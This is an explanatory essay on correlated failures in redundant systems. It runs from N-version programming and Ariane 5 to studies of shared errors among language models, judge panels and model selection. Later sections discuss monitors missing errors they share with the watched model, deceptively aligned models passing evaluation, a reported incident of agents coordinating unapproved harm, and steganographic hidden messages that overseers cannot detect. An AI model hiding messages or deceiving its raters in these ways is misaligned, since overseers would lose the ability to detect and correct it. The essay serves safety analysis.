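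The experiment was limited because students wrote the programs, which were short, at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this task, and that nobody should rely on it in critical systems without further evidence. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

### Why separate work is not enough

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already shown, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), why programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. They start by imagining all the programs that people might write to a given specification, some more likely to be written than others. For each case *x*, θ(*x*) is the probability that a program chosen at random from this population fails on it. Later authors call θ(*x*) the difficulty of the case.

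Now choose two programs separately. On a particular case *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), whatever the other does, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². But the system has to deal with whatever case comes up, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all cases, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

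P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the failure rate of the average program, so the first term is the probability of joint failure if programs failed independently. The second term, the variance of difficulty, is never negative and is zero only if every case is equally difficult.

Suppose that no program fails on 98 of every 100 cases, and that half of all programs fail on each of the other 2, the hard cases. The average program then fails on 1 case in 100. Two programs both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, or 50 of every 10,000 cases overall. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 1 case in 10,000. When one program fails, the case must be a hard one, so the other has an even chance of failing too.

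The same reasoning applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, perhaps because of how the plant maintains them, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

High reliability does not remove the problem. Eckhardt and Lee work through a hypothetical population in which the average program fails on only 2 cases in 10,000 and no case makes more than a tenth of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

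The formula describes the average over all pairs of programs that might be written. A particular pair can do better, and may never fail together. But nobody can tell in advance that they have such a pair, and keeping the teams apart does not produce one, because the model already assumes perfect separation.

### Methods that find different cases hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team draws its program from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, ask what happens if the teams have to work differently, for example with other programming languages or other ways of testing. Each method then has its own population of likely programs and its own difficulty function. If one team uses method A and the other method B,

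P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. In the extreme, where no case is hard for both, they never fail together.

Mixing methods is also a fairly low-risk choice. A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. If one method is much better than the other, a mixed pair can still do worse than two programs written by the better method.

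Doing better than independence is very hard, though. In the earlier example, half of all programs fail on each of 2 cases in 100. Suppose the same is true of method B, but with a partly different set of hard cases. The mixed pair does better than independence only if fewer than 1 in 50 of the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B. If 1 in 10 are, the programs fail together on 5 cases in 10,000, which is five times the rate under independence but a tenth of the rate for two programs written by the same method.

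The theory gives a good reason to force teams to work differently, but no way to tell which differences matter. A project manager can easily require another programming language, but finding out whether programs in that language fail on different cases is much harder, since it requires a large sample of programs written each way.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Writing *N* versions of a program costs around *N* times as much as writing one, so the technique was largely confined to safety-critical systems. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again. These models also make it practical to deliberately vary the programmer, the language and the tools.

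Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with the original specification, but had coding agents write the programs. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct code. The researchers used 23 models in five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model for one version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these 48 programs on a million random cases.

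Twenty-seven of them never failed. Among the others, two or more failed together on 429 cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. One very bad program makes this excess look smaller than the tenfold excess among the students. It failed on 10,469 cases, so often that it would coincide with others by chance, and it is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the 13 Pascal programs, fewer than 3 joint failures would be expected, and there were 419. The Rust programs and the Python programs also had 419 each. Joint failures occurred on only 429 cases across all three languages, so these must be nearly the same cases.

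Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. If two points are 2 kilometres apart and the third is 100 metres to one side of the midpoint between them, a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5 kilometres. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. For this mistake, that seems too generous to the programmers, because the specification was clear about what to test and their programs tested something else. Another recurring error, about how to compare angles, did come from an ambiguity in the specification.

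Changing the language or the agent gave little protection. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the nominally different methods had largely the same difficulty function.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and they call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, most of the improvement comes from outvoting the one bad program, which produced 56 per cent of all the individual failures. At most 429 of its failures can have coincided with another program's, so voting removed at least 10,040 of them. Averaged over the 48 programs, that accounts for at least 209 of the 256-failure drop. Discarding that program would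 have lowered the average to 173 without any voting.

Voting could do little about the shared mistake. The results are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 cases. If so, the 5,406 trios containing at least two of those 18 would fail on all 419, and only 46 of the 5,452 trios that failed at all would need another explanation. A program picked at random had a 56 per cent chance of having no observed failures, compared with 68 per cent for a trio picked at random. None of the 11 admitted programs by OpenAI Codex failed on any case, so a customer who knew that Codex was the best agent would have needed no vote, but nobody knew this until the million cases had been run.

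One specification with one notorious piece of geometry is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed any of three basic tests and combined the rest in groups of three and five.

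The researchers compared the improvement from voting with the improvement it would have produced if the programs had failed independently at the same rates. Groups of three achieved 43 per cent of that gain and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. Average reliability, which counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share of the gain achieved fell to about a quarter. Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt hardly helped.

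Failures coincided more strongly on difficult inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted size, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs that failed in different ways could share the same basic error. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged.

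No combination did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 by itself, and the most reliable mixed pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The study did not include the largest frontier models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind. The stronger models in the sample failed on more distinctive cases, which is encouraging for combining models from different companies, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

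### Aircraft, reactors and a rocket

Engineers rarely have 27 versions to choose from, and they usually make versions different deliberately instead of relying on chance. Airbus has taken this approach furthest with software. On its A310, two separate programs controlled the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that help an aircraft fly slowly. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. The later A320 has two types of flight-control computer with different processors, and each computer runs separately written programs that check each other.

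Boeing considered using separately written software for its 777, as Airbus had, but decided against it. It did use different processors, so that a flaw in one chip design would not disable every flight computer. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing rejected separately written software because separate teams would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and the engineers responsible for the whole aircraft. Those conversations are an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus gave more weight to mistakes in the code, while Boeing gave more weight to mistakes in the requirements, which separate programs would all inherit.

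The safety record does not show how much software diversity helps. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the field in 2001, they knew of no catastrophe caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse programs. But few operators had published data, and very reliable single programs might have had the same record. In one experiment with professional programmers and commercial standards, a second version caught about 70 per cent of the main version's failures. That is a worthwhile gain, but much smaller than it would have been if the two versions had failed independently.

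Backups can differ in more than their code. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude using different physical principles. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England has a computer-based emergency shutdown system and a second one that works without software. Because such systems take different measurements and work in different ways, they do not have to share a detailed specification. Their designers can still make the same wrong assumption about which emergencies might happen.

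The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, showed that an identical backup can fail for the same reason as the unit it is meant to replace. The rocket had two units that measured its motion, one active and one backup, with the same hardware and software. Its makers had reused the software from the smaller Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, the program in the backup unit tried to store a number related to sideways velocity in 16 bits, but the number was too large, and the unit shut down. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

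The inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions found that the designers had thought mainly about random hardware faults. Shutting down a unit and switching to its twin makes sense when a part breaks at random, but a software mistake is in both units from the start. A separately written program might have saved the rocket if its programmers had happened to leave more room for the number. But the number had been small enough on Ariane 4, so a second team working from that rocket's flight path could also have left too little room.

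### What backups do to organisations

Adding a backup can change how the rest of a system works and how people behave. Scott Sagan (2004), a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that these changes can make the whole system less safe. He was writing after the September 2001 attacks, when many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites.

Extra safeguards make a system more complicated and can cause accidents of their own. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Extra guards can also add danger. They back each other up against outsiders, but each one adds to the chance that a guard will help a thief. If 1 guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with ten guards has about a 1 in 100 chance of employing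 at least one who would.

People may also work less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking. Two inspectors who each expect the other to catch mistakes can together miss more mistakes than one inspector working alone. Managers may also use the added safety to take more risk. NASA managers accepted repeated damage to the rubber rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster rockets, partly because each joint had a second ring as a backup. In 1986, both rings in one joint failed during a launch on a very cold morning, and the shuttle Challenger broke up.

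Sagan's cases show that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Airliners have several engines and hydraulic systems, and nobody proposes removing some to make them safer. His argument applies most strongly where a safeguard depends on people's attention, or where people run the system harder because they have the safeguard. An AI developer who tests a model less before release because it has three monitors would be making the managers' mistake.

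In *When Failure Is an Option* (2009), the sociologist of technology John Downer argues that redundancy also serves to justify claims about reliability. Aviation regulators usually ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Nobody can run a test for that long, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that separately written versions do not get around this limit. Redundancy seems to make such a long test unnecessary. If tests show that a unit fails in one hour in 1,000, which is easy to measure, three such units appear to fail together in one hour in a billion.

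Multiplying the units' failure probabilities gives an accurate result only if the units fail independently, which nobody has tested. The calculation also leaves out whatever connects the units, and the possibility that one failure causes the next. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems so that the pilots could still steer if one or two failed, but fragments of the engine cut the lines of all three.

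Downer's criticism applies less to software, where regulators have been more careful. Littlewood and colleagues report that civil aviation guidelines let a company offer diverse programs in place of some standard checks, but only if it can show the specific benefit. Airbus did everything that certification would have required for a single program, and treated its separately written programs as an extra precaution.

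## Whether different AI models and safety methods fail differently

AI models are less independent of one another than programs that different teams write from scratch. Their developers train them on much of the same public text, use variants of the same design and copy one another's published methods. The premise that differently built systems seldom fail together therefore needs its own test on AI models, and several research groups have run one since 2025.

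### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, chance agreement was about 13 per cent and actual agreement was 42 per cent.

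These figures leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. They matter for any system that treats agreement as a sign of correctness, as the Swedish railway controller did, because language models often make matching errors.

Some pairs behaved almost as if they were the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost none.

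Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find out what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On the Helm leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. Predicted agreement was 60 per cent for two models of average accuracy and 74 per cent for two that were each one standard deviation above average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same improvement in accuracy added about 5 points, less than a shared developer (about 7) or a shared base architecture (about 8). On both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes even after the regression controlled for who built them.

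Errors in the answer keys may account for part of that last result. Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models through 5,406 of its questions. Of the 69 disputed keys, 63 were wrong, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was right. The wrong keys affect 1.2 per cent of the questions. That makes little difference to a model that misses 30 per cent of them, but it could account for nearly a quarter of the recorded errors of a model that misses 5 per cent. The best models would then appear to share mistakes when they had actually given the same correct answers. Wrong keys can't explain why weak models agree so often, since most of those models' errors are real.

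Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which takes the agreement between two models and removes the part that their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

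Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so the expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. CAPA is 0 when agreement is at this expected level and 1 when it is perfect. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that both nearly chose the same wrong answer count as partly similar.

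Shared mistakes make one model less reliable as a check on another. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers to grade the answers of other models. The judge marked wrong answers correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. A monitor would likewise miss the errors it shares with the model it watches.

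In another test, language models ranked job applicants for up to 20 simulated employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview from any of the 20 employers (0.75^20). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20 per cent. Some of those rejections were correct, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But an applicant whom one model undervalued would have had far fewer second chances than the number of employers suggests.

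### Panels of judges

Agreement between pairs of models does not determine how often a larger group fails together, so studies of whole panels are more useful. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's and DeepSeek's, but their votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones. They mainly had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the most common label counted as correct.

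The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 51, whereas fewer than one item would be expected to have all nine wrong if their errors were independent.

The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 items, and their shared answer was wrong on 29 of them, or one in eleven. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be wrong when they all agreed, so the models' unanimity was much weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. All nine also missed another 22 items, but their wrong answers differed, so a system that refused to answer without a consensus would have caught those cases.

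The whole panel's vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These comparisons slightly favour the best judge, because somebody has to know which judge that is. Kohli also tried weighting the better judges more heavily and using statistical methods that estimate each judge's reliability. These closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the actual vote and an independent one, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

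A benchmark of Colombian law shows the same pattern in a practical setting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Three other models also scored higher than the majority vote.

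The vote did worse than Gemini, its best member, mainly because the models missed the same questions and, when they did, chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, rather than simply because weaker models outvoted it. The 15 models were right about 75 per cent of the time on average. If they had failed independently, a majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, well above Gemini.

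For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. All the models got the other five wrong. Manrique and colleagues found that one of the five depended on an official resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none". The questions in a test can therefore cause joint failures that better models would not avoid, although real clients also ask ambiguous questions and leave out documents.

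### The limit on choosing among answers

Many systems that combine models output one of the models' answers. A vote picks the most common answer. A router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well. A cascade sends the question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the first answer seems unreliable. None of the three can be right when every model is wrong, so their accuracy is at most one minus the co-failure rate. This limit does not apply to a system that can refuse to answer, or to one that assembles a new answer from correct parts of several wrong ones.

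Chen measured that limit with 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of mid-2026. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, all 67 were wrong. The best single model got 83.6 per cent right. A perfect selector, one that found a correct answer whenever any model had given one, would have got 94.8 per cent. The most that any selector could gain is the share of problems on which the best model fails and some other model succeeds:

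16.4 − 5.2 = 11.2 percentage points.

The pairwise correlations did not show how low this limit was. The bell-curve model described earlier, given the correlations between all 67 models, predicted that they would all fail on 2.3 per cent of the problems, less than half the observed rate. The shortfall grew with the number of models, as it would if some problems cause every model to fail. The observed rate is based on only 17 such failures, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

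Systems also rarely get close to the limit. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen tried four routers, including a language model given a description of each model's strengths. The most successful router captured 9 per cent of the possible gain, which chance could explain, and two did worse than always using the best model. The wording of a question apparently contains little information about which model will get it right when the best ones disagree.

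The form of the questions also mattered a great deal. Chen gave models 79 difficult science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. Every model missed the same 10 questions when there were no options, but there was no question that they all missed when there were. Guessing explains most of the difference. If fifty models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million. At least one will almost certainly be right by luck, which counts as a success even though no selector could have recognised the correct answer. Multiple-choice tests therefore tend to understate how often models fail together, and most of the evidence on AI models comes from such tests. However, a panel of five language models marked the answers given without options, so mistakes shared by the markers could have affected the count.

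### Where the overlap comes from

The simplest explanation for why different models make the same errors is that they are trained on overlapping text. A mistake that is common on the web will end up in the training data of every developer who uses web text. Developers also train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which is called distillation and can pass on mistakes as well as skills. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so nobody has been able to measure how many of the shared errors come from shared training data.

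Models from the same developer tend to make more similar errors than models from different developers, but the difference is usually small. The number of companies behind a panel of models is therefore a poor measure of how many independent opinions it provides. In Chen's 15-model pool, error correlations on a mixture of subjects averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On harder questions, they were 0.40 and 0.38. Gorbett and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap, 0.36 against 0.26, when they used one kind of probe to read the models' internal activity. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

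That study of small models used Fermi estimation, which means roughly estimating an unfamiliar quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen models each answered the same questions many times. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 between models, on measures that keep a few enormous numbers from dominating. The errors also tended to be in the same direction, so if one model's estimate was much too high, the others' were probably too high as well. Similar training text could produce this pattern, and so could the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5 per cent.

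Competition may also limit how different the models on sale can be. In *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Roth (2026) borrows the idea from finance that easy profits don't last because somebody takes them. Roth argues that in a competitive market, a buyer should not be able to do much better than the best model at a given price just by combining cheaper ones.

Suppose that three models each cost a third of a cent per question and are right 90 per cent of the time, while a single model costs a whole cent and is right 92 per cent of the time. If the cheap models failed independently, a majority vote among them would be right 97.2 per cent of the time for the same price, and there would be no reason to buy the expensive one. If the vote is no more accurate than the expensive model, it must be wrong at least 8 per cent of the time, instead of 2.8 per cent. At least two of the cheap models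 must then miss the same question much more often than they would if they failed independently.

Roth proves such results for voting, routing and systems in which a reliable judge selects the answer. If routing brings little gain, no model can be far better than the others on a common and easily recognised type of question. If a reliable judge brings little gain, the models must nearly always be wrong on the same questions. Quarterly snapshots of commercial models on MMLU fit the theory. Combining the models brought small gains, their errors were concentrated and they specialised little.

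This reasoning applies even to models with different data and designs, so it is a useful addition to the other explanations. But it shows only what must be true if there are no bargains, not what makes the models alike. It also covers only the errors that customers notice and pay to avoid. A disastrous failure that happens once in a million uses would barely change a model's MMLU score or its price, so the market argument gives no reason to expect such failures either to overlap or to differ between models.

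Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from the website Future Shock, reports that joint failures became about four times as common when a set of models received instructions that severely contradicted each other. This was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't show how often contradictory instructions cause trouble in ordinary use.

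### Whether the questions are simply hard

A less worrying explanation, from Eckhardt and Lee's theory, is that models fail together because some questions are harder than others. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap in failures this explains.

Kohli finds that shared difficulty explains very little of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much the hundred people had disagreed about it, sorted the items into three levels of difficulty, and shuffled each judge's errors within each level. This removes every connection between the judges except difficulty. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8 per cent of the gap. Using ten levels instead of three raised this to 13.5 per cent, and across all the sets of questions between 66 and 87 per cent of the gap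 remained unexplained.

Zinner reaches almost the opposite conclusion from a collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between models was 0.498. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, which estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and predicts each model's chance of answering it correctly. After Zinner subtracted these predictions, the median correlation between the models' remaining errors was −0.018, or practically zero. Only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be included. In a later test, ten models answered the same 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence remained.

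These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Kohli and Zinner mean different things by difficulty. For example, a popular website might give the wrong date for a battle, and every developer might have trained models on it. People with a good history book would find a question about that date easy, so under Kohli's method difficulty cannot explain why the models share the error. Zinner's method estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. Because most models miss the question, it counts as hard, and its difficulty accounts for the shared error.

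An item-response model will therefore count many kinds of common cause as difficulty. It also fits the difficulties to the same failures whose overlap it then tests, so an average close to zero is not very surprising. However, disagreement among people is a rough guide to which questions are hard for a language model, so Kohli may have missed some real difficulty. Most likely, models fail together mainly on questions that are hard for language models, many of which are not especially hard for people.

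There is other evidence that difficulty in the everyday sense does not fully explain the shared errors. If a question is just hard to estimate, models should err in both directions, but the small models tended to err in the same one. Kohli's judges also all tended to label items as contradictions when people did not. Contradiction was the right label for only 16.5 per cent of the items, but on the items that all nine judges missed, 51 per cent of their errors were wrong contradiction labels.

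The rate of joint failure is the same whichever explanation is right. If two monitors both miss a dangerous command because it was hard to recognise, the command still goes through. Safety also depends heavily on the hard cases, because a monitor is most useful when a dangerous action does not look dangerous.

The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for language models but not for people, adding a person or a different kind of tool will help more than adding another language model. If it is hard for everyone, extra checkers will add little, and the system needs better information or a rule for refusing to act. If the system can recognise hard cases in advance, it can treat them with more caution, but it cannot do this when every model confidently makes the same mistake on a question that looks easy.

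### Choosing models that differ

Nearly all of these studies used whatever models were available. A designer who chose models for their differences might do better, if there were a way to find out which differences matter.

For a majority vote among different models to help, the models must be about equally good. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from the 15-model pool and found that, on average, a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 on easier ones. Another test used six models of similar accuracy and compared a mixed group of three with three separate attempts by the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 among different models and 0.80 between attempts by the same model. The mixed group was more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems, where the models were more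 alike, the advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to pick models that will make different mistakes, without using any questions with known answers. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts of the kind people type into chatbots, and used file compression to compare them. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two replies have patterns in common, the program can compress them better together than separately. With *C*(*x*) for the compressed length of a reply *x*, and *xy* for two replies joined end to end, the distance between them is

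(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}.

If each reply compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. It is close to 0 for identical replies and close to 1 for replies with nothing in common.

This distance alone did not help, as pairs that were further apart shared slightly more mistakes. The distance also depends on how long the replies are and which characters they use. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the bytes in every reply, measured the distances again and kept only the part of the original distance that the scrambled text could not predict. The remaining part depends on how a model orders and structures its text.

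On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models with a higher adjusted score gave the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their replies. The partial correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes after controlling for the score. The result is weaker with common compression programs such as gzip.

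Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and took the 200 most diverse. They compared these with other groups of equal accuracy, all deciding by majority vote:

| Per 100 questions | Most diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers. Roughly two-thirds of the difference came from more right answers, and the rest from more cases without a majority. All five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100, so diversity did more to break up wrong majorities than to prevent all five members from being wrong.

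A stricter rule did not increase the benefit. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions, but their answers were no more likely to be right. They sometimes disagreed on questions that a less diverse group would have got right. A designer who wants the system to refuse doubtful cases can get about the same result by tightening the rule for a less diverse group.

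A reduction of one in ten is real but small compared with the gains that independence would bring. Tieman and Markou think this is partly because there was little diversity to choose from, since the 38 models gave very similar replies despite coming from 20 providers. If so, a designer who needs a larger reduction will have to build different models, not only select from existing ones. The benefit may also differ for agents that use tools and act over many steps, which the study did not test.

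Zinner offers some further support for changing the model. The working paper predicted that giving models different sources of evidence would reduce shared failures more than replacing one model with another. In both tests, replacing the model reduced them more. But this also changed the service around the model, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

### Safety methods

There is much less evidence about whether models misbehave together than about whether they give the same wrong answers in tests. Tieman and Markou mention one incident, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved. Very few of the agents refused to take part. Tieman and Markou present the incident as a warning about near-identical agents, so it is not evidence about different ones.

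As well as relying on differences between models, developers use several safety methods on the same model, in the hope that one will work where another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) examine seven techniques for aligning AI systems and how far they share seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing to provide safety. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, using several of them would give no extra protection.

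Some familiar safety methods can fail for the same reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A cheaper version uses another AI model to do most of the rating. Both methods go wrong if the rater cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, because training then rewards convincing bad answers. Debate is meant for this situation. Two models argue for different answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge who could not have solved the problem alone decides between them. But if both debaters make the same mistake, as models often do, neither will point it out.

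All of these methods train a model on its behaviour during assessment. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training only to pass and means to behave differently later, would get good marks from human raters, AI raters and debate judges. A probe has a better chance of detecting such a model because it reads the model's internal activity and does not depend on its visible behaviour. Probes can fail for other reasons, for example if developers trained them on examples of lying that do not resemble real deception. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the cases that are hard for a probe and those that are hard for a human rater probably overlap less than the hard cases for two kinds of rater.

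Safeguards can also fail together for reasons outside their design. Each one takes money and time, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may drop several at once. Differences in their design then don't help, just as having several hydraulic systems didn't help on the DC-10.

Comparing the failure modes of safety methods can show designers which combinations provide less redundancy than they appear to, before building them. But it cannot replace measuring how often the methods fail together. The number of shared failure modes is a poor guide to risk, because two methods that share one very likely failure mode are a worse combination than two that share three extremely unlikely ones. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because developers' tests might not detect a failure such as deceptive alignment.

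## Combining models without knowing which of them are safe

Majority voting and monitoring work only if a program can compare the models' answers and the monitor can recognise harm. Multiple-choice tests meet both conditions. But a model that writes essays or software may do harm that no inspector could find in its output, which is the best argument for combining models without checking whether their answers look safe.

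### Harms that inspection cannot find

A language model writes by choosing each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list. Somebody who controls the model can make these choices depend on a secret message and a secret key, while they still look random to anyone without the key. The text reads normally and has normal statistics, but anyone with the key can recover the message. Cryptographers call this steganography. A model could use it to leak private data or pass instructions to another system.

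Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws on earlier proofs that detecting messages hidden in text is computationally intractable, even for a superintelligent overseer. With some schemes, nobody can remove the message without changing what the text means. In practice, paraphrasing a text often destroys the hidden message, though messages hidden with newer techniques can survive it.

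Planted flaws in software raise the same problem. NIST, the American standards agency, standardised a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which looked like the most elegant design available. Years later, it emerged that the National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in it.

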